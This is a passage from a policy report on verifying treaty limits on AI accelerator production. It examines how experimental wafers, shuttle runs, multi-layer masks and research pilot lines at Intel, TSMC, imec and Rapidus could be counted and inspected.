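D2's ceiling applied to the number of experimental wafers in the fab at any moment, rather than to the number that engineers started each year. In a fab that runs steadily, the two are related by a formula known as Little's law:

wafers in process = starts per week × weeks in process

A wafer took about eight weeks to get through D2. Rastogi does not give the ceiling, but if it had been 1,000 wafers, engineers could have started 125 a week, or 6,500 a year. If higher priority had cut the time to six weeks, the same ceiling would have allowed about 8,700 a year. A modern process takes around 120 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Panther stalks* (2025), so the same ceiling would allow only about 3,000 a year. Such a ceiling therefore limits yearly output only if inspectors also know how fast the wafers move, which the fab controls.

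The larger weakness was D2's policy on long-term holds. A hold stops a lot until someone gives permission to continue, usually because an engineer has to examine the lot or do something unusual to it. When engineers put a lot on long-term hold, D2 stopped counting its wafers. The engineers could then start another experiment in its place and later release the held lot back into the fab.

The following table applies this rule to the illustrative ceiling of 1,000 wafers.

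| Event | Moving through the fab | On hold | Counted | In the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fab reaches its ceiling | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Engineers put 200 wafers on hold | 800 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| They start 200 new wafers | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| They release the 200 held wafers | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The building contains more than 1,000 wafers from the third row onwards, but the count does not exceed 1,000 until the fourth. If the engineers never released the held wafers, or put another 200 on hold before releasing them, the count would never exceed 1,000. Rastogi reports that released lots disrupted the fab's schedule, but does not say whether anyone had to check the ceiling before a release.

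She called the policy a loophole, though possibly a necessary one, and D2 was still discussing whether held lots should count toward the limit. There was a reasonable case for leaving them out, since one of the fab's main aims in managing experiments was to avoid delaying products, and a held lot doesn't delay them. A treaty would have a different aim. A wafer held one step before the end of its route may carry dozens of nearly finished accelerators, and a cap that excludes held lots would miss them.

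It is hard to tell how much the rule mattered in practice. Rastogi lists checking for room under the ceiling as one of the steps for starting a lot and adds, "There usually is." The ceiling may have been generous, or engineers may have kept making room by putting lots on hold. She does not say how many lots they held or for how long.

The case is good evidence that a cap on wafers in process depends on how "in process" is defined, and that the people under the cap may control which wafers count. Engineers at D2 didn't have to forge anything to exceed the ceiling, because the hold was a normal status in the software. They wanted to run more experiments. Staff at an honest fab under a treaty would want the same, so inspectors might find a cap exceeded where no one had intended to cheat.

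The D2 case is much weaker evidence about a state that intends to cheat, since nobody at D2 was deceiving an inspector. Managers knew about the held lots, which remained in the fab, and anyone who counted the wafers on the shelves would have found them. Holds would therefore help a state hide accelerators mainly if inspectors relied on the fab's own total instead of counting the wafers themselves. A cap on starts, like the one described in the first section, would also avoid this problem, because each wafer would count once when it entered the process and a later hold could not remove it from the total.

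### Which engineering lots can yield chips

D2's experiments ranged from early process development to small changes in the Pentium II process, but many engineering lots elsewhere never become chips. Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues at the University of Hagen and the German chipmaker Infineon distinguished four types of engineering lot in *Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2019).

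| Type of engineering lot | Purpose | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product, full route | Develop a product | Every step in the fab, then the packaging plant |
| Technology, partial route | Develop the metal wiring process | Selected steps, including metal deposition, lithography, etching and testing |
| Equipment verification | Check that a machine works | Only the steps up to the second visit to a scanner |
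| New equipment | Check a newly installed machine | Only the steps up to the second visit to a scanner |

Only the full-route lots are certain to contain complete circuits. Lots for checking machines stop after at most two printed layers, which an inspector could confirm from the scanner logs or by looking at a wafer. Technology lots are less clear, because their value depends on whether the metal goes onto blank wafers or wafers that already have transistors. A declaration that separated full-route from partial-route lots would therefore let inspectors concentrate on the full-route lots, although they would have to make sure that the fab did not later extend a partial route.

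Ziarnetzky and colleagues also note that engineers request these lots at short notice, and their planning model treats demand for them as known only for the current period. A treaty that required fabs to declare experiments months ahead would therefore get poor forecasts. Declaring experiments when they are approved would fit how D2 worked. They also assume that engineering lots increase later capacity, because engineers learn to use the machines better, so a fab could have good commercial reasons to object to a tight cap.

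### Why a share of capacity is not a share of starts

Ziarnetzky and colleagues write that engineering lots can consume up to 30 percent of a fab's capacity. They cite works from 1995, 2002 and 2011, so the newest source is 15 years old, and "up to" suggests that many fabs use less. The figure is a reasonable warning that experiments can take up a large part of a fab, but a treaty negotiator can't use it to work out how many wafers to expect.

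Some experimental wafers use far more machine time than ordinary ones. In Rastogi's simulation, a full production lot occupied a scanner for about 93 minutes, or 3.7 minutes per wafer. A nine-wafer lot from early process development took about 56 minutes, or 6.2 minutes per wafer. A single wafer sent ahead to test the settings could block a scanner for 150 minutes while the machine waited for the rest of its lot. FabTime (2006), a newsletter from a company that sells fab management software, adds that engineers may reserve a machine for long periods, or run a large-batch machine nearly empty because an experiment cannot wait.

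Partial-route lots have the opposite effect. A chip at D2 had 20 printed layers, so each wafer in a lot that stopped after its second scanner pass used about a tenth of the passes of a finished wafer but still counted as one wafer start.

If engineering wafers make up a share *e* of starts and each uses *r* times as much machine time as a production wafer, then

share of capacity = re / (re + 1 − e)

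A 30 percent share of capacity corresponds to 18 percent of starts at *r* = 2 and 46 percent at *r* = 0.5. For the imaginary fab with 20,000 starts a month, that would be about 3,500 or 9,200 engineering wafers. Both figures are well above the 1,000 in the first section's example, and even D2's share of 10 percent would mean 2,000.

In Rastogi's data, the experimental share of a single fab's wafers depends on how they are counted. She puts experiments at 10 percent of the flow, but the weekly figures she used to check her simulation include about 1,120 experimental wafers out of 7,180 at the critical scanners, or nearly 16 percent. These figures count a wafer again each time it returns for another layer. A treaty with a percentage cap would have to specify whether it meant wafers started, machine time or passes through a scanner, because a fab's operator could otherwise choose the most favorable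 measure.

### Where the records become hard to follow

Most of the 25 wafers in a product lot usually stay together, so an inspector can follow the lot as a unit. Engineers often divide an experimental lot into child lots, treat each one differently and recombine them later. The table shows the lot sizes Rastogi used for D2's critical scanners, based on the fab's database.

| Lots arriving at the scanners | Single wafers | 2 to 24 wafers | Full lots of 25 |
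|---|---|---|---|
| Early process development | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Process improvement | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Experiments on a process already in production | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Products | 10% | 15% | 75% |

Single-wafer lots were the most common size in early development at D2, though they would look odd in an account that assumed 25 wafers per lot. Products also generated some, because technicians sent single wafers ahead to test a machine. D2's ceiling counted wafers, so splitting a lot did not change the total. If a treaty capped lots instead, a fab could exceed the cap by splitting one lot into five, or stay below it by merging small lots into larger ones.

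Engineers might split a lot of 25 wafers into two child lots of 12 and send the remaining wafer ahead. Two wafers from the first child lot then go to a microscope laboratory, and the other 23 recombine. If the software records only the size of each lot, an inspector can't tell whether the missing two are the ones in the laboratory or two others that somebody removed after the merge. The inspector needs a number on every wafer and a record of every split and merge. D2 already marked lot numbers on the silicon, so adding wafer numbers would be a small extra step.

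A late lot is harder to notice when its route changes, because it may be repeating an earlier step or waiting for an engineer to approve the next one. FabTime lists holds, splits, merges and non-standard processing times among the normal features of development lots. If such a lot disappeared for three weeks, the fab could give several believable explanations, and checking each one would require a different document.

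Scrap adds to the uncertainty. Development lots often start with poor yields, according to FabTime, which makes their sizes vary even more. If a lot shrinks from 25 wafers to 19, an inspector would need the sealed storage suggested earlier to check what happened to the other six.

Some fabs also do not separate experiments from products in their databases. FabTime's software can sort lots by an owner code, such as manufacturing, engineering or development, but the newsletter notes that a fab may use the same codes for development and production. An inspector at such a fab would have to identify experiments by product name, and the fab would have to change its record-keeping before it could comply with a duty to declare them.

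Test and monitor wafers cause a different problem, because most of them are never meant to carry a product. Engineers run test wafers through a machine to show that it is fit for use, and they use monitor wafers to measure, for example, the thickness of a film. At D2, a scanner that had not run a process for about a week could drift and needed a new test. In Rastogi's simulation, a full lot of test wafers reached the scanners every eight hours on average, or about 525 wafers a week, compared with about 7,500 visits by production wafers. These figures are rough, because she adjusted the arrival rates so that her software could handle them.

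Fabs can also strip and reuse test wafers, so one purchased blank may enter the process several times. If the account counted each use as a start, starts would exceed purchases. Leaving out test wafers altogether would let someone label a blank as a test wafer and put a real product on it. But that wafer would still have to pass through every machine on the product's route, and dozens of scanner visits would look very strange for a wafer meant to test one machine.

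### Early production and samples

A fab may sell chips from wafers it ran while still developing a process. Ziarnetzky and colleagues assumed for simplicity that all engineering lots were unsaleable, but acknowledged, without giving quantities, that real supply chains include saleable samples. At D2, experiments on a process already in production used ordinary product lots and changed only small details, often to improve the yield. Many dies from such a lot could work as well as those from any other Pentium II lot, but Rastogi does not report whether Intel sold them.

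Larger quantities can come from risk production. Barchart's *Intel Advances Next Generation 18A-P Chip to Risk Production* (2026) explains that a fab uses this stage to confirm its yields and process before the full commercial launch. These wafers fit both of a treaty's categories, because they carry a real design through a complete route and may have a customer waiting, but engineers are still using them to learn how the process behaves. If the treaty exempted all wafers on an unqualified process, a fab could extend the exemption by delaying the final paperwork.

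### Intel's Oregon fabs in 2025 and 2026

Intel still uses development fabs for commercial production. Its main development site is now in Hillsboro, Oregon, where engineers developed 18A, the process for its Panther Lake laptop processors. John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, told a conference in late 2025 that Intel initially gets its wafers for any new process from Oregon. Tom's Hardware quoted him describing the work there as technology development followed by "quasi high-volume manufacturing" and saying that most, if not all, of that year's Panther Lake wafers came from Oregon.

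Intel announced in October 2025 that it was making Panther Lake at Fab 52, its new commercial fab in Arizona, and heise online's *Manufacturing process 18A* dates the start of mass production there to July. These statements are compatible with Pitzer's because a wafer started in Arizona in July would have finished around November if it took 120 days. Oregon could therefore have supplied nearly all the wafers completed in 2025, even though the Arizona fab was already running.

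Oregon kept making 18A wafers after Arizona caught up. In January, Intel (2026) reported that 18A had reached high-volume manufacturing in both states. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) cites an estimate by BlueFin Research Partners that the two sites together make about 30,000 18A wafers a month, but the estimate doesn't give Oregon's share. Intel also makes some of the dies for Panther Lake on its newest type of scanner at D1X, a development fab in Hillsboro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel sells those dies and also uses them to learn how the scanner works.

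Panther Lake is not primarily an AI accelerator, so these wafers would probably fall outside the MIRI draft's definition of AI chips, though an accelerator made on the same process would fall within it. BlueFin believes that 18A has reached roughly 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a wafer lot could yield about 700 dies as large as the H100's. If Intel's development fabs in Oregon match that figure, they could make accelerators about as efficiently as a commercial fab.

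Intel (2026) announced in June that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, had entered risk production, and TechSpot places that work at D1X. TechSpot also reports that Intel plans to begin high-volume production of 14A, the generation after 18A, at D1X and to use its Ohio fabs as the second site. A treaty that exempted development fabs by name would leave the first commercial wafers of each new process outside the account.

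## TSMC's CyberShuttle and other shared prototype runs

All the experimental wafers at D2 belonged to Intel. A shuttle wafer carries designs from many organisations, some of which never deal with the fab directly. An inspector therefore has to find out who owns each design and where its copies go.

TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, has run a shuttle service since 1998. According to TSMC's *CyberShuttle*, the service covers processes from 0.5 micrometres, which dates from the 1990s, to 2 nanometres, TSMC's newest. TSMC starts up to 10 shuttles a month and claims that sharing a mask set cuts the cost of a prototype by up to 90 percent.

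GlobalFoundries, a large US-based foundry, offers a narrower range of processes through its *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program*. The most advanced is 12 nanometres, and the company starts a run only when enough customers have signed up.

### From booking to delivery

Universities and small companies often book through an intermediary such as Europractice, which several European research institutes operate. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) gives the following dates for a 7-nanometre run.

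| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Last day to reserve space |
| 6 February 2026 | Deadline for a signed quote or purchase order |
| 11 March | Customers submit a trial version of their layout |
| 5 April | Customers submit the final layout |
| 7 April | Tape-out, when the layouts go to TSMC for mask-making |
| 6 August | Estimated shipment |

A customer reserves an area of the exposure field, often called a seat, and pays according to the seat's size. The intermediary and TSMC can check the trial layout for errors before the deadline. After tape-out, TSMC merges all the layouts into one, makes the masks and processes the wafers, which takes about four months at 7 nanometres. Technicians then saw the wafers apart, sort the dies and send each customer its own.

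The list of designs on a shuttle can change until shortly before tape-out. Muse Semiconductor, a US company that resells space on TSMC's shuttles, lets customers cancel or postpone without charge until the final layout is due, seven days before tape-out. If a treaty required declarations at booking, they would therefore include many designs that nobody ever made. Declarations at tape-out would be more accurate and would still reach inspectors months before the dies existed.

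Customers receive few dies. GlobalFoundries includes up to 100 in its basic fee, and Muse Semiconductor supplies 100 from 300-millimetre wafers. USJC, a Japanese foundry, delivers 60 dies per wafer from seats of about 4 by 4 millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 whole exposure fields, so USJC's customers may get nearly every copy on a wafer. If a foundry processes more wafers than it needs for these deliveries, it will have leftover copies.

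Staff at the fab may not know how many of the dies work. Europractice's *Terms and Conditions* require the wafers to pass the foundry's standard electrical tests but don't guarantee that any customer's design will function. The customer tests that in its own laboratory. A wafer account can therefore record how many copies of a design the fab printed and shipped, but usually not how many worked.

### How much silicon a seat provides

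An H100 die could not share a shuttle in practice, because it fills 95 percent of the exposure field. If the die were as wide as the field, it would leave a strip only 1.7 millimetres high. A die this large needs its own mask set, so its prototypes will appear in the account as engineering lots.

Shuttle seats are much smaller. Tower Semiconductor's *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Shuttle Program* divides each field into up to 16 tiles of 5 by 5 millimetres, some of which the Israeli foundry keeps for research and test structures. A field of 26 by 33 millimetres could hold 30 such seats, ignoring the narrow gaps for the saw. With 60 fields per wafer, a lot of 25 wafers carries

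60 × 25 = 1,500 copies

of the design in each seat. Together these copies cover 37,500 mm², the area of about 46 H100 dies before any yield loss. The table shows how this figure changes with the number of wafers and seats.

| Seats held by one customer | Area from 2 wafers, in H100 dies | Area from 25 wafers, in H100 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 46 |
| 4 | 15 | 184 |
| 15 | 55 | 691 |
| 30 (the whole field) | 111 | 1,382 |

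Two wafers are enough to supply 100 dies to every customer, so the number of wafers in a real shuttle lot matters. TSMC's description of the service does not include that number, but in a press release, TSMC (2000) described a shuttle as a lot of up to 20 wafers and guaranteed each customer 40 dies. Twenty wafers would have carried hundreds of copies of each design, so most copies must have been surplus whenever TSMC ran a full lot.

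At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield model used earlier predicts that 88 percent of 25 mm² dies would work, compared with 1.7 percent of H100 dies. One seat in a full lot would then produce as much working silicon as about 41 H100 dies. If a fab printed 46 H100 dies on the same process, it could expect fewer than one to work.

These comparisons use only die area and assume that the small die comes from a process as advanced as the H100's. A customer would need about 520 dies of 25 mm² to match the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A standard delivery of 100 dies equals about three H100s. Matching the 700 working H100s from one good engineering lot would take 228 standard deliveries.

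### Accelerators built from small dies

Seats of this size would matter much only if small dies could together replace a large one. Nvidia's Blackwell already combines two dies, but both are large. Replacing one H100 die with 5 by 5 millimetre dies would take 33 of them, and each would need circuits along its edges to exchange data with its neighbours.

Suppose these circuits occupy a strip half a millimetre wide around the edge of each die. The strip would take up 36 percent of a 5 by 5 millimetre die, but only about 7 percent of a die the size of the H100's. A real design might need connections on only two or three sides, but the small die would still lose a larger share of its area. It would also be hard to connect to high-bandwidth memory, because each memory stack is about 11 millimetres wide, more than twice the width of the die.

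A designer would probably choose a larger seat, which Tower Semiconductor sells for an additional fee. Eight dies of 10 by 10 millimetres match the area of an H100. The same strip takes up 19 percent of each die, and each side is almost as long as a memory stack. The yield at 0.5 defects per square centimetre is still 61 percent. Each die would take up four standard seats, so a full lot would again carry 1,500 copies, with the combined area of 184 H100 dies.

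The dies would then need memory and advanced packaging, which the foundry's shuttle service does not normally supply, and someone would have to write software for the new chip. A state that controls an advanced fab could much more easily divert an engineering lot with a finished accelerator design. The small-die route makes more sense for a buyer without a fab, who could order from a foundry abroad, perhaps under a false name.

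### When a shuttle becomes a production run

A customer can get more than a few samples from a shuttle by ordering extra copies, buying most of the seats, or moving to a cheap mask set of its own. Foundries and intermediaries have different rules for each option.

Extra copies are easy to get. Muse Semiconductor accepts orders for them at tape-out and for up to six months after the first shipment. Orders placed after tape-out must be for at least three times the standard quantity, or 300 dies from 300-millimetre wafers. Muse also sells corner wafers for the same price as an ordinary additional wafer. The fab deliberately varies the process on these wafers to see whether the design still works. Europractice treats orders of more than 200 dies as routine but adds one to three weeks to the delivery time.

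Some intermediaries advertise small-scale production. Tech Design Forum's *Share and share alike*, an article from about 2007 by the US shuttle service MOSIS, gives a range of 40 to several thousand dies and suggests that an order could cover "even an initial production run". Fraunhofer IIS's *Foundry Services* lists a shuttle "with additional volume" of 100 to 1,000 chips, as an option between its normal prototypes and an engineering run of about six wafers. *MPW and Small Volume Production services* describes how CERN uses shared runs to reduce the cost of prototypes and small production quantities. A customer ordering 25 mm² accelerators could exceed the 16 H100-equivalent threshold within Fraunhofer's range.

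X-FAB, a European foundry that specialises in older processes, has the strictest published rule. X-FAB's *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon* rules out volume production with shuttle masks but does not define how many wafers that means. The rule is presumably commercial, intended to make customers who need many chips buy a full mask set. A treaty could adopt the same prohibition but would need to specify a wafer limit.

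Under *Dedicated Production Runs*, from the Trusted Access Program Office, a US defence office, production begins when a client places its first production order, after confirming that the prototype works. The client may then order unlimited wafers, which the fab makes with the masks from the prototype run. This test is convenient for an inspector, who only needs to see the order. It would fail if a customer kept reordering "prototypes", because prototype and production runs would use the same masks and produce the same chips.

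A customer can apparently buy most of the seats on a shuttle without breaking any published rule. Tower Semiconductor states no maximum number of tiles per customer, and neither TSMC nor GlobalFoundries gives one in its service description. Europractice wants customers with several chips to put them in a single reservation, so one reservation may cover several designs. An inspector therefore could not determine how much of the field one customer holds by counting reservations.

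Prices discourage customers to some extent from buying most of a shuttle. Muse Semiconductor (2018) charged $3,850 per square millimetre for full blocks on one of TSMC's 65-nanometre processes, which comes to $3.3 million for the entire field. Tech Design Forum put a complete 65-nanometre mask set at $1.5 million in about 2007, and the price had probably fallen by 2018. The comparison is rough because the shuttle price includes wafers, but a customer that needed more than about half the field would usually have saved money by buying its own masks. A customer that buys most of a shuttle should therefore have to explain why.

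A single buyer can have honest reasons to take many seats on a shuttle run. NW-AI Hub, a US research consortium based at Stanford, books whole exposure fields and shares them among its members. NW-AI Hub's *CXR MPW Shuttle* limited its 40-nanometre pilot run to 20 users and let them order as many wafers as their projects needed, at cost. The next run uses TSMC's 28-nanometre process, with tape-out planned for November 2026. A cap on seats per buyer would prevent the hub from booking this way but would not stop 20 separate buyers who were secretly working together.

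### Masks that carry several layers of one design

A customer can also reduce mask costs without sharing a wafer. *Hybrid multi-layer mask* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2012), a TSMC patent, describes how. A production mask might hold four copies of the same layer, which the scanner prints together. A multi-layer mask instead holds four different layers of one design, separated by wide borders. The scanner prints one layer across the wafer while blocking the other three. For the next layer, it uses another part of the same mask.

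This requires a quarter as many masks, and Europractice's *Volume Production* estimates that it lowers mask costs by about 60 percent. It is slower, because the scanner needs four exposures to cover an area that a production mask covers in one. Each image also has to fit in a quarter of the field, which leaves about 200 mm² for a die after borders. An H100 wouldn't fit, but four dies of this size would match its area.

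For a treaty, these runs deserve more attention than ordinary shuttles. All the dies on the wafer belong to one customer, so 25 wafers could provide almost 1,500 H100 dies' worth of silicon before yield loss, about 32 times as much as a single 5 by 5 millimetre seat. The fab may still describe the run as a prototype.

Published rules differ on whether customers may use multi-layer masks for production. X-FAB allows them for prototypes only. Europractice offers multi-layer runs at X-FAB and other foundries, yet says that customers can use a successful mask set for low-volume production "under certain conditions", which it does not name. TSMC has also been more permissive than X-FAB. When it introduced its multi-layer service in about 2007, Electronic Design's *TSMC Announces Multi-layer Mask Service* described the service as suitable for prototypes or "small volume production runs".

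Lin and colleagues propose using multi-layer masks for some layers and full production masks for the rest, which would make the distinction even less clear. If the pilot run succeeded, the fab would keep the production masks and replace only the others, so the customer would already own part of its production mask set while still testing the design. An inspector could recognise a multi-layer run from the scanner log, which would show about four times the usual number of exposures for the layers made with multi-layer masks. An ordinary shuttle would not show this increase, so inspectors would need to see its masks or a list of what they contain.

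### One wafer with many owners

In the wafer account, a shuttle wafer looks simple until technicians cut it up. One finished wafer then becomes packets of dies for many customers, and the account has to continue in dies if it is to follow them. For each design:

copies printed = shipped + stored + destroyed

The table applies this to three designs on an imaginary shuttle of four wafers with 60 fields each.

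| Design | Printed | Shipped | Stored for later orders | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University sensor | 240 | 100 | 0 | 140 |
| Start-up's radio chip | 240 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Small AI accelerator | 240 | 100 | 140 | 0 |

The left-hand figure is more reliable than any comparable figure for an engineering lot, because the masks determine how many copies of a design each exposure prints and the scanner logs the exposures. Customers can confirm what they received. An inspector therefore knows that 140 accelerator dies should still be in storage and can count them. The "destroyed" entry is weak for the same reason that "scrapped" is weak in an ordinary wafer account.

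Foundries and intermediaries publish little about surplus dies. Europractice's terms transfer ownership to the customer on delivery but don't specify who owns copies that nobody ordered. Muse Semiconductor accepts further orders for six months after shipment, so either spare wafers or the masks must remain available for that long. Muse's published rules don't cover what happens to the leftovers.

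As with scrap from engineering lots, a treaty would have to require supervised destruction or storage of unclaimed dies. If a full lot left 1,400 unclaimed dies of 25 mm², they would cover little more than half a sheet of A4 paper, though their small size also makes them easy to steal. When Muse Semiconductor ships a whole wafer, it has the other customers' designs removed first. The same step could destroy surplus accelerator dies before the wafer left the site, without disturbing other customers.

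Intermediaries make it harder to identify the owners. Europractice's *MPW Fabrication* describes how the service buys standard blocks on shuttles and resells them in smaller pieces. Slides hosted by the Swiss research institute PSI list a standard block of 6 mm² and a minimum piece of 1 mm² for TSMC's 28-nanometre process, so six universities could share one block. Muse Semiconductor also combines several customers' projects into one block and submits it to TSMC. In both cases, the foundry's order may show only one buyer.

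NW-AI Hub adds another step because it books through a wafer broker. To find a design's owner, an inspector might have to go from TSMC to the broker, then to the hub, then to a university laboratory. The broker, hub and laboratory may each be in a different country from the fab, and a treaty might give inspectors no right to see the intermediaries' records. A simple remedy would be to refuse any design on an advanced shuttle unless the intermediary has named the design's final user to the fab.

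Intermediaries can also shut down while designs are in progress. Efabless, a US company that organised low-cost shuttles, closed unexpectedly in early 2025. One of its customers was Tiny Tapeout, a service that combines many small designs by students and hobbyists on one chip. Tiny Tapeout (2025) told its customers that it had moved most of the affected designs to a shuttle at the German research institute IHP and submitted them all to a second shuttle, run by the software company Cadence. It could send the IHP chips only to the EU and Switzerland, and only on loan. The Cadence shuttle provided 40 bare dies per seat, too few for everyone who had submitted a design.

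These chips posed no risk, but a wafer account that followed each design through the original intermediary would have lost track of it. The same designs appeared on two shuttles at different fabs, and the people who received the IHP chips did not own them. The fab should therefore record each design and its final user itself.

### The case for a light rule

Most shuttles have little to do with advanced AI chips. Of the 42 TSMC runs in Europractice's 2026 schedule, one uses a 7-nanometre process, six use 16 nanometres and the other 35 use older processes. The schedule leaves out any 7-nanometre runs in the second half of the year, for which TSMC had not yet announced dates. The same seems true of TSMC's larger customers. TrendForce's *IC Design Leaders Scramble for 2nm Advantage as TSMC Launches September CyberShuttle* (2024) cites chip design companies that found relatively few projects below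 7 nanometres on CyberShuttle.

A rule that covered all AI designs regardless of manufacturing process would catch many harmless ones. Under the MIRI draft, a student's 65-nanometre test chip for running neural networks would probably count as an AI chip because the student designed it primarily for AI computations, even though its computing capacity would be tiny compared with an H100's. A limit based on the process and the total area shipped to each customer would exclude it.

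Universities rely on shuttles because they can't afford their own mask sets. In 2018, Muse Semiconductor charged $4,700 for one square millimetre at 65 nanometres, including 100 samples. It asked customers to reserve 8 to 12 weeks ahead because TSMC's shuttles often sold out. Its presentation to researchers included a timetable for meeting a major conference's deadline. If a treaty office took three weeks to approve a design, a doctoral student could miss both the shuttle and the conference.

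The delay could be longer for start-ups. TrendForce reported that TSMC accepted projects for its 2-nanometre shuttle twice a year, and that companies that missed the first opportunity could fall up to six months behind. Small companies also have few alternatives. Pratyush Kamal of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Capacity Is Limiting Who Competes At Leading Edge Nodes* that reserving enough advanced wafers at TSMC was probably impossible because Nvidia and Apple could buy all the capacity. A tight cap on shuttle wafers would hurt a start-up with one seat much more than Nvidia, which can pay for its own masks.

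However, some shuttle customers are large companies. MOSIS reported that over a third of its business came from chipmakers with their own fabs, and almost half from companies with at least 500 staff. Electronic Design's *Share and Share Alike Among Wafers* (2007) gives nearly the same proportions. The figures are almost 20 years old and MOSIS was promoting its service, but they still make it hard to justify a blanket exemption as help for students and start-ups, since large companies would benefit too. Treaty inspectors would also want to track the dies of start-ups that design AI accelerators.

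The evidence supports exempting older processes and requiring a short declaration for advanced ones, without approval before tape-out for ordinary quantities. The fab could report the number of wafers, the area each final user holds and the number of copies it ships. An order that took a user above a set total would prompt a closer review. The total would have to count the user's orders on all shuttle runs, because otherwise the user could stay below it by placing small orders on several runs.

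### Keeping designs confidential

Shuttle customers would object most strongly to declaring their designs, since the other customers on the wafer may be competitors. NW-AI Hub lists intellectual property worries among the barriers that keep researchers away from commercial shuttles. Muse Semiconductor's customers must sign a confidentiality agreement with both Muse and TSMC. Europractice's terms bind each side to secrecy for five years and treat the foundry's yield data as confidential even when customers work it out themselves.

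Inspectors would also have trouble getting a complete layout from the customer, because many designs include blocks licensed from another company. Europractice says the owner of such a block sends it to a team at TSMC, which inserts it into the layout before tape-out. TSMC may then be the only company with the whole design, and it would need consent from both the customer and the block's owner to show the design to anyone.

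A declaration could leave out the chip's layout. Europractice already has customers fill in a questionnaire when it needs to check whether their chips fall under EU controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Customers must also promise not to use a shuttle for weapons of mass destruction or for military purposes in countries under an arms embargo. A treaty questionnaire could cover the die's size, its process, the number of copies, the final user, and whether the chip is mainly for AI computation. These answers would not help a competitor much, although a start-up might not want rivals to know it was developing a 2-nanometre chip. The treaty office could keep the names secret and publish only totals.

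A dishonest customer could describe an accelerator as a video processor. The fab's engineers could check the layout they already have, where large blocks of repeated multiplication circuits would be hard to disguise. But they work for the company under inspection, which wants to keep its customer. An inspector could instead examine a few randomly chosen layouts on a computer inside the fab, without taking copies away. Customers might accept that for the few shuttles on advanced processes, especially if the inspector looked only at designs whose owners had ordered unusually large quantities.

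## Research pilot lines at imec and Rapidus

The companies that run CyberShuttle and the Oregon fabs already sell chips in large numbers, so their experiments take place beside ordinary products. Two advanced lines, NanoIC in Leuven, Belgium, and Rapidus's line in Hokkaido, Japan, have no commercial products yet. Companies and universities do joint research on the NanoIC line, while Rapidus makes prototypes as a step towards selling 2-nanometre chips. Both lines have scanners that could print parts of an accelerator, so a treaty would have to define when such a line counts as production.

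### Owners, machines and capacity

| | NanoIC | Rapidus's pilot line |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | imec, a research institute | Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 |
| Funders | EU, national and regional governments, industry | Japanese government, private companies |
| Process | 2 nm and several later generations | 2 nm |
| Lithography | EUV, with a high-NA scanner due in March 2026 | EUV |
| Wafer capacity | No published figure | No published figure |
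| Outside users | Chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities, start-ups | Prospective customers and design partners |
| Status in late 2026 | Research under way since the opening in February | Prototypes, reportedly without working on-chip memory |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest layers of an advanced chip. High-NA EUV scanners have optics that resolve finer detail, but their exposure field is half the standard size, so they could print an H100-sized die only by joining two exposures.

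NanoIC has a budget of €2.5 billion. According to Evertiq's *EU launches NanoIC, Europe’s largest Chips Act pilot line* (2026), the EU provides €700 million, national and regional governments provide the same amount, and industry provides the rest. Techzine's *Imec opens NanoIC line for ultra-advanced chips* names ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV scanners, as the largest private contributor. Imec already had standard EUV machines, and heise online's *Chip Research* gives 18 March 2026 as the planned arrival date for the high-NA scanner.

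The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists work on four generations of transistor, from 2 nanometres to 0.7 and beyond, along with new types of memory and wiring. The project aims for technology readiness levels 3 to 6 on a nine-level scale, which run from an experimental proof of concept to a demonstration in realistic conditions. This is well short of a finished product, and companies are meant to take the results to commercial foundries. Rapidus, an imec partner, has access to the institute's pilot line.

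According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, the government agency NEDO owns the buildings and machines of Rapidus's line and leases them to the company. The government became Rapidus's largest shareholder in February 2026 and can veto major decisions. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) puts total state support at about ¥2.4 trillion (roughly $15 billion) by April. A treaty should therefore place its duties on the operator of a line rather than the owner. NEDO presumably keeps its own list of machines, which inspectors could compare with Rapidus's, but the state under inspection controls the agency.

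Rapidus based its process on one that IBM announced in 2021 and sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn it. The pilot line's EUV scanner made its first exposure on 1 April 2025. By June, Rapidus had connected more than 200 machines, according to the trade magazine AEI.

Neither operator has published how many wafers its pilot line can process. The cleanroom "capacity" that imec (2026) gives, over 12,000 square metres, is floor area. Rapidus plans to start about 6,000 wafers a month when production begins and around 25,000 within a year, but these figures are for the future fab.

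An inspector could estimate the upper limit of a line's monthly output from its scanners. Suppose a line has one EUV scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV layers. The line could process about 4,300 wafers in a 30-day month. A research line would normally process far fewer, but even one with a single EUV scanner could make a substantial number of accelerators if its process worked.

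### How a research line runs

The most detailed accounts of daily work on research lines are old. *Daily Scheduling for R&D Semiconductor Fabrication* (Liao, Chang and colleagues, 1996) describes scheduling software for a pilot line at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute and tests it on records from September and October 1993. *Analysis of Production Control Methods for Semiconductor Research and Development Fabs* (Ramamurthi, Kuhl and Hirschman, 2005) simulates a small fab using data from the Rochester Institute of Technology. Modern processes have more steps and different machines, but the causes of irregular work that both studies describe probably still apply.

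The Taiwanese line handled tens of wafer types at a time, with only a few lots of each and at most 24 wafers per lot. This makes sampling less useful, because an inspector who checks one lot learns little about the next.

Engineers on the Taiwanese line also added experimental and inspection steps to existing routes every day. They had no reliable data on how long the new steps would take, so experienced staff made rough estimates. A route that the operator declared when a lot started could be out of date by the following week, so an inspector would need the log of changes as well as the original plan.

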